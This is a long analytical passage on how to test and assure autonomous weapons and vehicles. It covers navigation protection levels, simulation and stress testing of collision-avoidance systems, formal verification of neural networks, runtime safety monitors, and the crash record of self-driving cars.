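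A protection level can be much larger than a typical error. Suppose the drift of one nautical mile per hour is a 95 per cent figure for errors to either side of the route, and the errors follow a normal distribution. After 40 minutes, the sideways error is below 1.2 km on 95 per cent of trips, but the bound that only one trip in 100,000 exceeds is about 2.8 km. This bound is wider than the box, so the vehicle should never attack on inertial navigation alone. Keeping the bound below 1 km would require a perfect position fix from a landmark no more than about 14 minutes before firing. An alert limit of 100 metres would require one within the last minute and a half.

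These figures depend on the normal distribution, which often fits large errors badly, and they omit faults. Satellite receivers check for faults with a method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which uses more signals than the receiver needs for a position. If one satellite's signal is wrong, it will usually be inconsistent with the others. The receiver adds up the discrepancies and raises an alert when the total is too large.

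Some faults are too small or too well hidden for this test, so the protection level has to cover them as well. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, use this formula:

protection level = g × λ + k × σ

Here σ is the ordinary spread of the position error, and k is the number of spreads needed to meet the permitted risk. λ measures the largest disagreement a fault could cause and still have a realistic chance of passing the test. g is the position error per unit of disagreement for the fault that does the most harm and is hardest to detect.

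ICAO's manual distinguishes two causes of a RAIM alert. Either the receiver has found a fault, or it has too few well-placed satellites to check for one. In the second case, the position may still be accurate. Testers should record the two cases separately. If the example vehicle breaks off because it cannot check a position that is in fact accurate, this reduces its availability but is not an integrity failure.

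### Why learned visual navigation is harder to bound

Bruvik and colleagues, at Stanford University and Airbus, adapted RAIM for an aircraft that locates itself from a picture of a runway. A neural network marks known points on the runway, such as its corners, and the system calculates the aircraft's position and orientation geometrically from those points. Four corners provide eight image coordinates. Calculating position and orientation requires six, which leaves only two for checking the others.

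In the simulation, the runway was 3 km long, and each marked point had a typical error of one pixel. With four corners marked, the protection level along the direction of flight was more than 700 metres at 2 km from the runway and more than 400 metres at 1 km. It was so large because a head-on view changes little as the aircraft moves forward. With 30 marked points, the protection level at 1 km fell below 26 metres. Taking the aircraft's orientation from another instrument also reduced the level at 2 km to below 140 metres.

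The bounds are reliable only if the fault rates used to calculate them are. Decades of monitoring show how often satellites fail, but nobody has similar records for neural networks that mark points in pictures. Bruvik and colleagues assumed that each point was wrong once in 10,000 times, independently of the others, and allowed a total risk of one in 100,000. Suppose haze raised the fault rate to one in 100. Even with independent faults, two of the four corners would be wrong in about 6 pictures out of 10,000. A check based on four corners cannot detect these double faults, which alone would occur about 60 times as often as the total risk allows. Haze would also tend to hide both far corners at once, so double faults could be even more frequent.

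A second difficulty is that the check looks for inconsistencies, so it can miss errors that are consistent with one another. If the network marked all four corners on a parallel runway of the same size, they would fit together perfectly. Bruvik and colleagues note that the protection level is infinite without an assumption about which faults can occur. For the example vehicle, choosing the wrong crossroads is a consistent error, and spoofing can be another if the false signals agree with one another.

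The network's estimates of its uncertainty must also be accurate. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a case in which a network placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too close and the consistency check caught the mistake. But if the stated uncertainties are smaller than the real errors, the check may raise too many alerts for the system to be usable. The protection level will also be too small, because it is proportional to those uncertainties.

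Researchers are beginning to collect the missing data. *PASS* (2026) is a simulator that produces landing images and inertial measurements along with the true errors, so that others can develop bounds from them, but it does not compute protection levels. Bruvik and colleagues still have to measure fault rates on real runway images before anyone can use their bounds in flight. An army would have to go much further, because landmarks on a battlefield may be under snow or no longer standing, whereas a runway's corners are fixed points that surveyors have measured.

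### Trials without satellite signals

The US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, flew a magnetic navigation system on an Embraer 170 airliner from Puget Sound towards southern Alaska and back. After 4 hours 23 minutes without satellite guidance, location accuracy was 89 per cent better than with older backup methods, according to TechRadar. If this means 89 per cent less error, and the older method drifted by one nautical mile per hour, the error would have fallen from about 8.1 km to 0.9 km. That is very good over an ocean, but it is almost as large as the distance from the centre of the example box to its edge. *US DIU quantum sensing flight test advances GPS-free aircraft navigation* (Singsit, 2026) says the system can guide aircraft across open oceans, which is a broad claim to base on one route.

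The Australian company Q-CTRL measured small variations in gravity aboard a ship in the Coral Sea and says that its position errors stayed within one nautical mile. That accuracy is useful for a ship in open water, but one nautical mile is nearly twice the error that the example vehicle could tolerate at the centre of its box.

A closer comparison is Lumberjack, an expendable strike drone that Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ flew with magnetic navigation in the summer of 2026 (D'Urso, 2026, *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations*). SandboxAQ calls this the first known public test to combine magnetic and visual navigation on such an aircraft, according to 24 Канал. The combination makes sense because magnetic sensors can work when cloud blocks the camera's view, and the camera can help where the magnetic map is poor. A successful demonstration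 flight shows only that the method can work, but an official deciding whether to approve the system would also need to know how often it gave a wrong position without an alert.

Navigating against an enemy who jams, spoofs and changes tactics is harder than flying without satellite signals. The US Army has two systems for this, MAPS, which is mounted on vehicles, and DAPS, which soldiers carry. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported in early 2025 that it had completed operational tests of both, but its summary gives no position errors, so outsiders cannot tell how well the systems performed under jamming.

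Companies have few chances to run such trials themselves, because a jammer strong enough for a realistic test can also disrupt civilian receivers. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that most commercial firms cannot get access to test areas with conditions like those in the field. The US Air Force's research laboratory plans to fly aeroplanes and helicopters in varied conditions over land and sea, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force to fast-track capability development for GPS-denied operations*.

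The test location matters as much as the jamming. Inside Defense reports that Pentagon evaluators criticised the US Navy for testing Knifefish, an underwater mine-hunting drone, in areas similar to those where its developers had trained and tuned the classification software. Teams testing image matching could easily make the same mistake. They should use routes the developer has not seen, and test in winter with maps made from summer images.

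### Boats and the collision rules

The US Navy has published unusually detailed figures for uncrewed ships. On the open sea, a ship can tolerate a much larger position error than the example vehicle, but it must follow the international collision regulations (COLREGs) to avoid other vessels. These rules determine, for example, which of two vessels on crossing courses must give way.

Four uncrewed ships had 183 such encounters during a Pacific deployment that included the exercise Integrated Battle Problem 23.2. DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing ‘inappropriate’ interactions at sea* reports that the software handled more than 80 per cent exactly as expected. In about half of the rest, it acted lawfully but surprisingly, which matters because other crews have to predict what a ship will do. The navy classed 14 encounters, or 7.7 per cent, as inappropriate.

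People intervened 157 times during the exercise, and the navy considered 48 of these a concern, about one every 42 hours. Sensing and perception accounted for 17 and manoeuvring decisions for nine. Heavy rain could make a wave or a cloud look like a solid object, which the ship then turned to avoid. In another case, rough seas led a ship to take a heading on which it detected more false objects and so manoeuvred even more. The ships also sometimes had trouble returning to an area they had been ordered to stay in, a fault that would be serious in a weapon allowed to attack only inside a set area.

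Counts like these need a consistent way of scoring each encounter. *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* (Heistand and Payne, 2025) uses a weighted average of ten measures, each normally between 0 and 1, including the size of the first turn, the number of course changes and the time lost. The closest distance to the other vessel counts three times, and the distance when crossing its bow counts twice. In one simulated encounter, a ship changed course and speed repeatedly, passed at 1.89 nautical miles when the limit was 2, and scored 0.74. In another version, the ship made one clear turn, passed at 1.97 nautical miles and scored 0.99.

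The average helps developers compare software versions, but it would make a poor pass mark. A ship that came as close as one nautical mile, half the minimum permitted distance, could still score 0.88 if it did everything else perfectly. That is higher than the score of the hesitant ship, which stayed nearly twice as far away. Heistand and Payne do not set a pass mark but suggest deriving one from the scores of qualified human ship handlers in simulators. An approving authority should add a separate minimum distance that good marks elsewhere cannot offset.

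Their method covers encounters between two vessels in sight of each other, but not encounters with several vessels or Rule 19, which governs ships in restricted visibility. They ran their sea tests on calm days so that weather would not affect the comparison. Yet Shephard Media's *How adverse weather conditions affect autonomous USV navigation* reports that higher sea states caused problems for the navy's autonomous ships. A good score in calm, clear water is therefore weak evidence of how a vessel will perform in fog or heavy seas.

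Remote supervision may not be a reliable backup. DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* found that an uncrewed minesweeping boat, tested in 2019, could not adequately inform its remote operators of navigation hazards. DOT&E's *Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel (LRUSV)* notes that its later assessment of a Marine Corps boat, from May 2024, is classified.

### Testing whether the vehicle detects that it is lost

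To test the example vehicle's warnings, the army needs an independent record of the vehicle's true position. An ordinary satellite recorder would fail under the same jamming, so the test range might use laser tracking or surveyed markers instead. Testers can plot the true error against the protection level at each moment, in a chart that Navipedia calls a Stanford diagram. Whenever the error is larger than the protection level, the protection level is wrong, even if the vehicle does no harm. Points where the error is only just smaller than the protection level are near misses.

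Testers have to measure the delay before an alert from the moment the true error exceeds the limit. If they start timing only when the software detects a problem, a vehicle that takes ten minutes to detect the error and then breaks off within two seconds would appear to pass.

Waiting for rare faults would take too long, so testers should create them. They can shift the vehicle's map by 500 metres, cover a camera with snow or feed in a false satellite position that drifts slowly sideways. If the vehicle detects 59 out of 59 independent faults of one kind, testers can be 95 per cent confident, by the zero-failure bound, that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of them. If such faults affect one mission in 50, fewer than one mission in 1,000 would have an undetected one. The army needs separate evidence for the one-in-50 rate, which spoofing can make much higher.

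Testers also have to run missions without faults and count unnecessary alerts, since each one can end a mission that would have succeeded.

The safe response to an alert depends on what navigation information the vehicle still has. According to ICAO's manual, a pilot switches to other navigation aids or to a procedure that tolerates a larger error. The example vehicle should disable its weapon first and then, like the pilot, continue only with what its remaining sensors can support. Driving home is a poor default, because the vehicle would navigate by the same wrong position. Halting may be better in an empty field, but could be dangerous on a railway crossing, and an aeroplane cannot halt at all. Testers therefore have to trigger the alert at different points in the mission and follow each response to its end.

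Testers should also check what the vehicle does when it regains a position fix. The first new fix may come from a spoofer or a false match, so the vehicle should keep its weapon disabled until a second, independent source confirms the position. In a trial, testers can feed the vehicle a convincing false position just after the alert and see whether it resumes the attack.

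## What simulation and mathematical proof can establish

In a simulator, engineers can repeat the example vehicle's mission a million times with a different false position each time, without endangering anyone, whereas on a test range the army can give the vehicle only a few false positions a day. For a few properties, engineers can also prove mathematically that no case in a stated set leads to a failure. Both methods use a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, so the results apply to a real mission only if the model is accurate in the ways that affect them.

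### How a simulator tests the vehicle

A scenario generator first sets the route, weather, traffic and enemy. Sensor models then compute what the cameras, radar and lidar would receive. The vehicle's software processes this data and issues commands, and a motion model calculates where the vehicle goes next. The sensing, software and motion steps repeat many times per simulated second until the mission ends. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends running the vehicle's actual software whenever practical, on a simulator that the government owns, so that the developer does not control the test.

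Speed is a large part of simulation's appeal. Even if each simulated mission takes the full 40 minutes, 40 computers can complete 3,000 missions in about two days. Running missions faster than real time saves more time, but according to the guidebook, software designed to run in real time may then behave unrealistically.

In the simplest approach, Monte Carlo simulation, the generator draws scenarios at random from a statistical model of ordinary conditions. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, describes this as a common way to evaluate such systems. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a model of this kind from radar recordings of American airspace, but an army is unlikely to have comparable records of where its enemies hide tanks.

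Most random scenarios are uneventful. The army could use importance sampling to concentrate live trials in smoke, but the method is more powerful in a simulator because it can adjust many quantities together there. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applies it to other drivers' lane changes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses it to test a whole driving system, including its learned perception, on a simulated highway. The tests took between a twentieth and a half of the time that ordinary random sampling would have taken.

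In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the system's surroundings and searches for ways to make the system fail. It gets a higher score for failures caused by likely events than for those caused by unlikely ones. Without this scoring rule, the search would return useless results, since an oncoming driver can cause a collision with almost any car by swerving at the last moment.

### A search for near-collisions

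Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision warning system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. When two aircraft are about 20 to 40 seconds from a possible collision, ACAS X tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical rate. The method searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically.

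Each search began with a realistic starting situation. The algorithm chose the random numbers that determined how the simulated pilots flew before they received an instruction. After the first instruction, the pilots took five seconds to respond and then obeyed perfectly. If the aircraft missed each other, the algorithm lost points in proportion to the distance between them, so even failed attempts helped guide the search. It tried the more promising choices again and varied what followed.

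The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, using 2,000 simulated encounters per situation, and from 25 of 100 with three aircraft, using 1,000 per situation. The two experiments took 300,000 simulated encounters in total, and computing time rises in proportion to that number.

Timing caused several of the failures. In one, the system told an aircraft to climb while a second aircraft was below it. The two crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot began the climb from below the second aircraft. The system later reversed its instruction, but the pilot's response was again delayed and came too late. Other near-collisions involved steep turns, fast climbs or pilots who at first flew against the instruction.

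The three-aircraft search exposed a fault in coordination. The aircraft exchanged messages in pairs to determine which would climb and which would descend. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages and the same climb rate to follow, so they closed on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault, but the search found it without being directed to it.

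Lee and colleagues also searched for cases where ACAS X failed but TCAS, the system it was replacing, did not. They ran 3,000 attempts from each of 2,700 starting situations on both systems, a total of 16.2 million simulated encounters, and found such cases from 10 of the starting situations. A reverse search of the same size, for cases where only TCAS failed, found them from 22. An army could use this method to find errors that retraining has added to a network.

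The algorithm started from situations likely to lead to a near-collision and searched for ways to cause one, so the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. The other 82 situations were not necessarily safe, because the search may have missed a failure. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the experiment tested the system's decisions but not its ability to detect other aircraft.

### Checking the simulator against live tests

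Testers have to validate the simulator as well as the vehicle. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing treats simulation as a complement to live data and requires testers to check how accurately the simulation represents the system and its environment.

Engineers can check a simulator by repeating live runs in it. Suppose testers drive the example vehicle towards a tank 50 times and record the light, the weather and the distance at which the vehicle recognises the tank. Engineers then recreate each run in the simulator and compare the results. Under the Department of Defense guidebook, they should compare the spread of the results as well as the average. If the average distance is 600 metres in both sets, but the standard deviation is 150 metres in the live runs and 50 metres in the simulator, the simulator matches the average but greatly underestimates failures. If the distances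 are normally distributed, the vehicle would come within 300 metres of the tank without recognising it on about 2.3 per cent of live runs, but on only about one in a billion simulated runs.

Testers should also withhold some live runs from the engineers. Engineers can make a simulator reproduce 50 runs they have seen by adjusting enough settings, so a correct prediction of runs they have not seen is much better evidence that the simulator is accurate.

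Vehicle motion is relatively easy to model, at least on firm ground, because it depends on a few measurable quantities such as mass, tyre grip and braking force. Sensor data is harder to model because it depends on everything within the sensor's range. Rain, fog and smoke, for example, contain too many light-scattering particles to simulate individually, so engineers usually use an average density, which misses the patchiness of real smoke.

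Suppose a lidar can detect a lorry 50 metres away if at least 2 per cent of the normal signal returns. In uniform smoke with a visibility of 100 metres, about 5 per cent returns, so the lidar always detects the lorry. Now suppose visibility along the beam is 300 metres half the time and 60 metres the other half. The average density of the smoke is the same, but the returning signal alternates between 37 per cent and 0.7 per cent, so the lidar misses the lorry half the time. A simulator that used the average density would report no misses.

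Clutter causes a similar problem for radar. A signal may bounce off a fence, a wet hedge and the ground before it returns, and register as an object where there is none. To simulate this, engineers would have to model the shape, material and wetness of everything nearby. They simplify the scene instead, which may remove the reflections that cause false detections. The guidebook calls the difference between simulated and real conditions the "reality gap", and notes that closing it takes money and computing time.

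An automated search can make a poor sensor model more misleading, because it may find failures that exist only in the simulator. If simulated smoke has a sharp edge that real smoke lacks, the search may return hundreds of cases in which the vehicle brakes for the edge. Testers therefore have to check a sample of the failures on a real vehicle.

### Whether simulation alone is enough

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues that no data-driven system "can be matured to the point of successful deployment by only using simulation". Her evidence is that developers of self-driving cars did not anticipate the two most common kinds of crash, which involve braking for nonexistent objects and mishandling other people's unexpected actions. Both emerged only on public roads. A simulator contains only what engineers put into it,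 so it will not include a shadow that looks like an obstacle unless someone suspects that shadows can cause this error. Cummings wants governments to invest in physical test ranges and share the cost with companies.

Simulations are most convincing when engineers can compare them with real events. In a crash reconstruction, engineers use skid marks, damage and final positions to work out how the vehicles moved, then replace one of the drivers with the autonomous software. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has done this with fatal crashes in Arizona. Its software avoided most of them in simulation, though the company had an interest in the result. Because the scenarios came from real accidents, they were not limited to dangers the engineers had imagined. Simulation also avoided the danger of repeating a fatal crash on a track. But there is usually no record of what a lidar would have received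 at the scene, so a reconstruction is better evidence of how software reacts to a car it has detected than of whether it would have detected the car.

Matched track tests can supply some of the missing evidence. Engineers run the same software through the same scenario on a closed track and in the simulator, then compare when the vehicle detected the obstacle, when it braked and how close it came. If the results agree across a wide range of scenarios, engineers have good reason to rely on the simulator for similar ones, but a match on a dry track would not justify relying on it in fog.

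Cummings has the stronger case on the narrow claim about using simulation alone, and Department of Defense guidance supports her position. How much live testing a simulator can replace is harder to settle, and depends on where failures start. Braking for a shadow starts in the sensors, which simulators reproduce least well. The near-collisions in the ACAS X search came from the timing of instructions and responses, which a simulator can reproduce well. No air force would stage the search's 300,000 dangerous encounters with real aircraft. For the example vehicle, engineers could use simulation for most tests of whether it breaks off when its position becomes unreliable, but they would need live trials to measure how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank in smoke.

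Test ranges have a related weakness because their staff decide which vehicles and people to put there, even though the sunlight and mud are real. Range testing would probably reveal that a certain shadow makes the vehicle brake, but it might not reveal how the vehicle reacts to a farmer who does something nobody thought to stage. Once either failure occurs in the field, engineers can recreate it in a simulator and vary it thousands of times to find out how widespread it is.

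### What a proof about a neural network covers

Engineers can simulate only a sample of possible scenarios. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a property holds for every case in a stated set. For a neural network, the property is usually that every input in set A produces an output in set B.

Researchers have studied this most closely with ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. It uses a few numbers, such as the distance, direction and speed of an approaching aircraft, to choose one of five instructions: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design used lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a proposal to replace the tables with 45 neural networks that take up about 3 megabytes.

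*UR4NNV* (2024) tests its verification method on ten safety properties of these networks. In one well-known property, set A contains the situations in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and set B contains the outputs that command a turn. Each network has 300 internal units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. For any given combination of units that output zero, the calculation is linear and a computer can check it exactly. There are up to 2^300 such combinations, about 10^90, so verification software has to rule out large groups of them at once.

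A successful proof covers every point between the cases a tester might try, but researchers can often prove only part of the property they wanted. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 regions of one network's inputs. The proofs ruled out every wrong instruction in 125 regions, but only particular wrong instructions in the other 52.

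A network that gives the required instruction in every such region may still not prevent a collision, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft moves after each instruction and what the network commands a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings of the two aircraft to a grid, which left a finite number of cases. They then worked backwards from every possible near-collision, one second at a time, to see whether the encounter could have begun with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart.

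They found such a path in less than a minute, and the original networks, without the rounding, also failed on the same path. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the system turned it back into danger. In another, the probable cause was a jump in an input. The angle to the other aircraft changed from −180 to +180 degrees, two values for the same direction, and the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one a few seconds before the near-collision.

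Random simulation was much worse at finding these cases. When one aircraft was climbing or descending relative to the other, it produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters. In every near-collision found across 150 million such encounters, the system's own aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or less. Bak and Tran found one at 964 feet per second by working backwards.

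The networks were designed for speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second by the aircraft carrying the system, but Bak and Tran could not prove safety across that whole range. They proved it for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,320 km/h), and also for a case in which the two aircraft had fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. The proof for the faster range took 32 minutes on a large server and covered 3.7 million cases. Both proofs apply to the version with rounded inputs, not to the original networks. They also assume that sensors are perfect, turns are immediate and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed.

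The analysis checked for collisions once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, would get 2,400 feet closer between checks. That is more than twice the width of the danger zone, so a near-collision could begin and end without being detected. Bak and Tran note that a more conservative calculation could cover continuous time. The networks were an early prototype, so their failures are not evidence about equipment now in service.

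Researchers have had more success with simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved the safety of two systems that its researchers designed themselves, based on early versions of ACAS X. Simplifying a system so that its safety can be proved can be a good engineering decision, provided that the simplified version is the one used in flight.

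### Why nobody can write the specification for "is a combatant"

In the ACAS Xu case, set A consists of distances, angles and speeds, and a distance below 500 feet counts as a collision, so everyone can agree on whether a given case belongs in the set. To prove that a network recognises combatants, engineers would have to define the set of all images that show one. Nobody can write that definition in terms of pixels, and if someone could, the weapon could use it instead of the network.

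Higher image resolution would not solve the problem, because an image often does not show enough to determine a person's legal status, which depends on conduct and circumstances. A person carrying a rifle in a field may be a soldier, a hunter or a police officer. In a single frame, a soldier who is trying to surrender may look the same as one who is about to attack, so two identical images can require different answers.

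Engineers can prove a more limited property, called local robustness. They might take a picture that the network labels "tank" and prove that the label stays the same if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 2 per cent. An enemy then cannot change the label of that picture with alterations that small. But if the picture actually shows a tractor, the proof shows only that the network will mislabel the slightly altered versions too. The proof also does not cover fog, a new viewing angle or a net over the vehicle, all of which change pixels by much more than 2 per cent.

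Proof is more useful for the ordinary software around the network. Engineers could prove that the example vehicle never sends a firing command when its estimated position is outside the box, or when the protection level exceeds the alert limit. That guarantee would help a commander, but the vehicle could still send the command from outside the box if its position estimate were wrong.

### How a runtime monitor works

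A runtime monitor lets designers use a learned controller without proving that it is safe, because they can verify the simpler monitor instead. On the example vehicle, the process would have four steps.

1. The untrusted controller, a neural network that drives, proposes a speed and a steering angle.
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle would stop if it followed the proposal for a moment and then braked hard.
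3. If the vehicle would stop short of every known hazard, a switch passes the proposal to the wheels.
4. If it would not, the switch cuts off the controller and starts the safe fallback, a simple program that brakes in a straight line.

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still work. At 60 km/h, with braking of 4 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the vehicle needs about 43 metres to stop. If dust limits its sensors to 30 metres, a monitor that waits until they detect a ditch will brake too late. The monitor would have to limit the speed to about 49 km/h as soon as the dust appeared.

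According to the Department of Defense guidebook, defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. The monitor also uses computing power and needs its own verification.

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the untrusted controller. The automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, perhaps after blacking out under high acceleration, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It then returns control to the pilot. It waits until almost the last moment, because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The Air Force credits it with saving several pilots.

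This works so well partly because the problem is narrow. The ground does not move, the hazard is easy to define, and climbing is nearly always safer than staying on a collision course. The system does not have to determine whether the pilot chose the right target.

In 2022 and 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, and flight limits restricted what the controllers could do. The flights showed that a learned controller can handle a fighter in fast manoeuvres with these safeguards, but they provide much less evidence about how one would behave without them. The Department of Defense guidebook lists the X-62A as a surrogate platform, on which engineers test autonomy software before installing it in the intended aircraft.

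The fallback can itself be dangerous. The guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required airworthiness and safety processes. Before it flew, a team of experts traced how each command could cause harm if it came at the wrong time, lasted too long or did not come at all. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. One concern was that the manoeuvre for returning control from the software to a human might not be safe.

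### The safe fallback for a weapon in flight

A ground vehicle can usually stop when something fails, but a missile that stops flying falls on whatever is below it, so its designers have to choose among imperfect fallbacks.

| Fallback | What it requires | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Circle and wait for a new decision | Wings and spare fuel | The fuel runs out before anyone decides |
| Fly to an empty area chosen in advance | A reliable position | Under jamming, the area may not be where the software places it |
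| Explode in the air | Enough height | Fragments fall over a wide area |
| Disarm the warhead and crash | A working fuze | The body still hits at speed, and explosive remains on the ground |

Late in the flight, most of these fallbacks are no longer possible. A missile that travels at 250 metres per second and can turn at five times the acceleration of gravity will miss its target by about 100 metres if it turns away 500 metres out. If it identifies the target as a bus only at 300 metres, it has 1.2 seconds left and can miss by about 35 metres, even if it reacts instantly. An explosion at that distance may still kill the passengers, so disarming the warhead is the better fallback. A small drone flying at 50 metres per second would have six seconds to cover the same 300 metres and could turn back. A shell cannot turn back, so every check has to happen before the gun fires.

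For some weapons, holding fire is also dangerous. If a monitor stops Phalanx from shooting at an incoming missile because the radar data look doubtful, the missile may hit the ship. Designers have to weigh the risk to the crew against the risk to an airliner or a friendly aircraft, and a simple fallback cannot resolve that tradeoff.

A monitor can enforce limits that someone can write down, such as the boundary of the permitted area, the time allowed and the largest acceptable position error. It cannot check that the target is a combatant, because nobody can write that condition down precisely, which is also why it cannot be proved. Testers should therefore measure, in each kind of visibility, how far from the target the weapon recognises a protected object and how close it can get and still turn away or disarm in time. The fallback does not protect the passengers on a bus if, in fog, the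 weapon recognises the bus only when it is too close to abort.

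## What the road record of self-driving cars shows

Companies must file crash reports with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can also demand their internal data. A company that discovers a safety defect must file a recall, even if the remedy is only new software. These records show how automated vehicles fail on public roads, where engineers and range officers do not choose the obstacles.

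The road record covers two kinds of vehicle. In a car with driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), the software steers and brakes while a person watches the road and takes over when necessary. Driverless taxis, such as those Waymo runs in about ten American cities, have nobody at the wheel.

### Crashes and stoppages in poor visibility

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, including the fatal one. FSD has relied on cameras alone since Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021. To compensate, Tesla added software meant to detect when conditions have degraded the camera images and warn the driver.

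In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, glare or dust had impaired the cameras, and the software either did not detect this or warned the driver only immediately before the impact. In further crashes that investigators found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver who gets one second's warning and needs 1.5 seconds to react will not brake before the impact, and at 105 km/h the car travels 29 metres in that second.

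Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened, and began work on an update the next day, in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company has since said that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the problem with glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had the update. That month it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles and added six recent incidents.

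The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) would also suit an army's test team. NHTSA asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how much time passes between an obscured area coming into view, the software recognising the problem, and the warning. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA thinks is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Tesla had until 12 August to reply, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the website Electrek. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* treats the investigation as still open after a crash in October 2026.

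The nine crashes show one way that FSD can fail, but not how often it does. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many miles its cars drove with FSD each month, and suspects that gaps in Tesla's records led to under-reporting.

Bright light was also the first explanation for a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla on Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, drove under a lorry's trailer that was crossing the highway. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. The sky may not have been the main reason, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify traffic crossing the car's path. A highway with junctions was therefore outside the system's operating conditions in any light, but the car still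 let the driver switch Autopilot on there. In March 2019 another driver died when his Tesla, also on Autopilot, went under a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida.

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the car's sensors, which included radar and lidar that work in the dark, detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. The software then failed to classify her, switching its label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each switch it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed braking for one second, because engineers had added a pause to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. Both faults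 were in the software, so testing the sensors in the dark would not have revealed them.

In April 2023, several driverless Waymo cars stopped in dense fog on a residential street in San Francisco and blocked other traffic. The cars had detected that visibility was too poor, which FSD failed to do, but they handled the stop badly, halting in the road instead of somewhere out of the way.

Three years later an empty Waymo in San Antonio drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit and was swept away. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Its detection worked at least well enough to identify the hazard, but its planning failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's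 interim remedy was to keep the cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding.

Cummings had counted earlier cases of Waymo cars in floodwater as missed detections, because lidar cannot measure the depth of water. Depth data would have helped in San Antonio too, but a car without it can still stop at suspicious water. Stopping can hold up traffic, as it did in early May when a Waymo stopped at water on an Austin street while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to witnesses in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

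Inattentive supervision, a factor in the Williston and Tempe crashes, is still a problem. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at the moment of impact.

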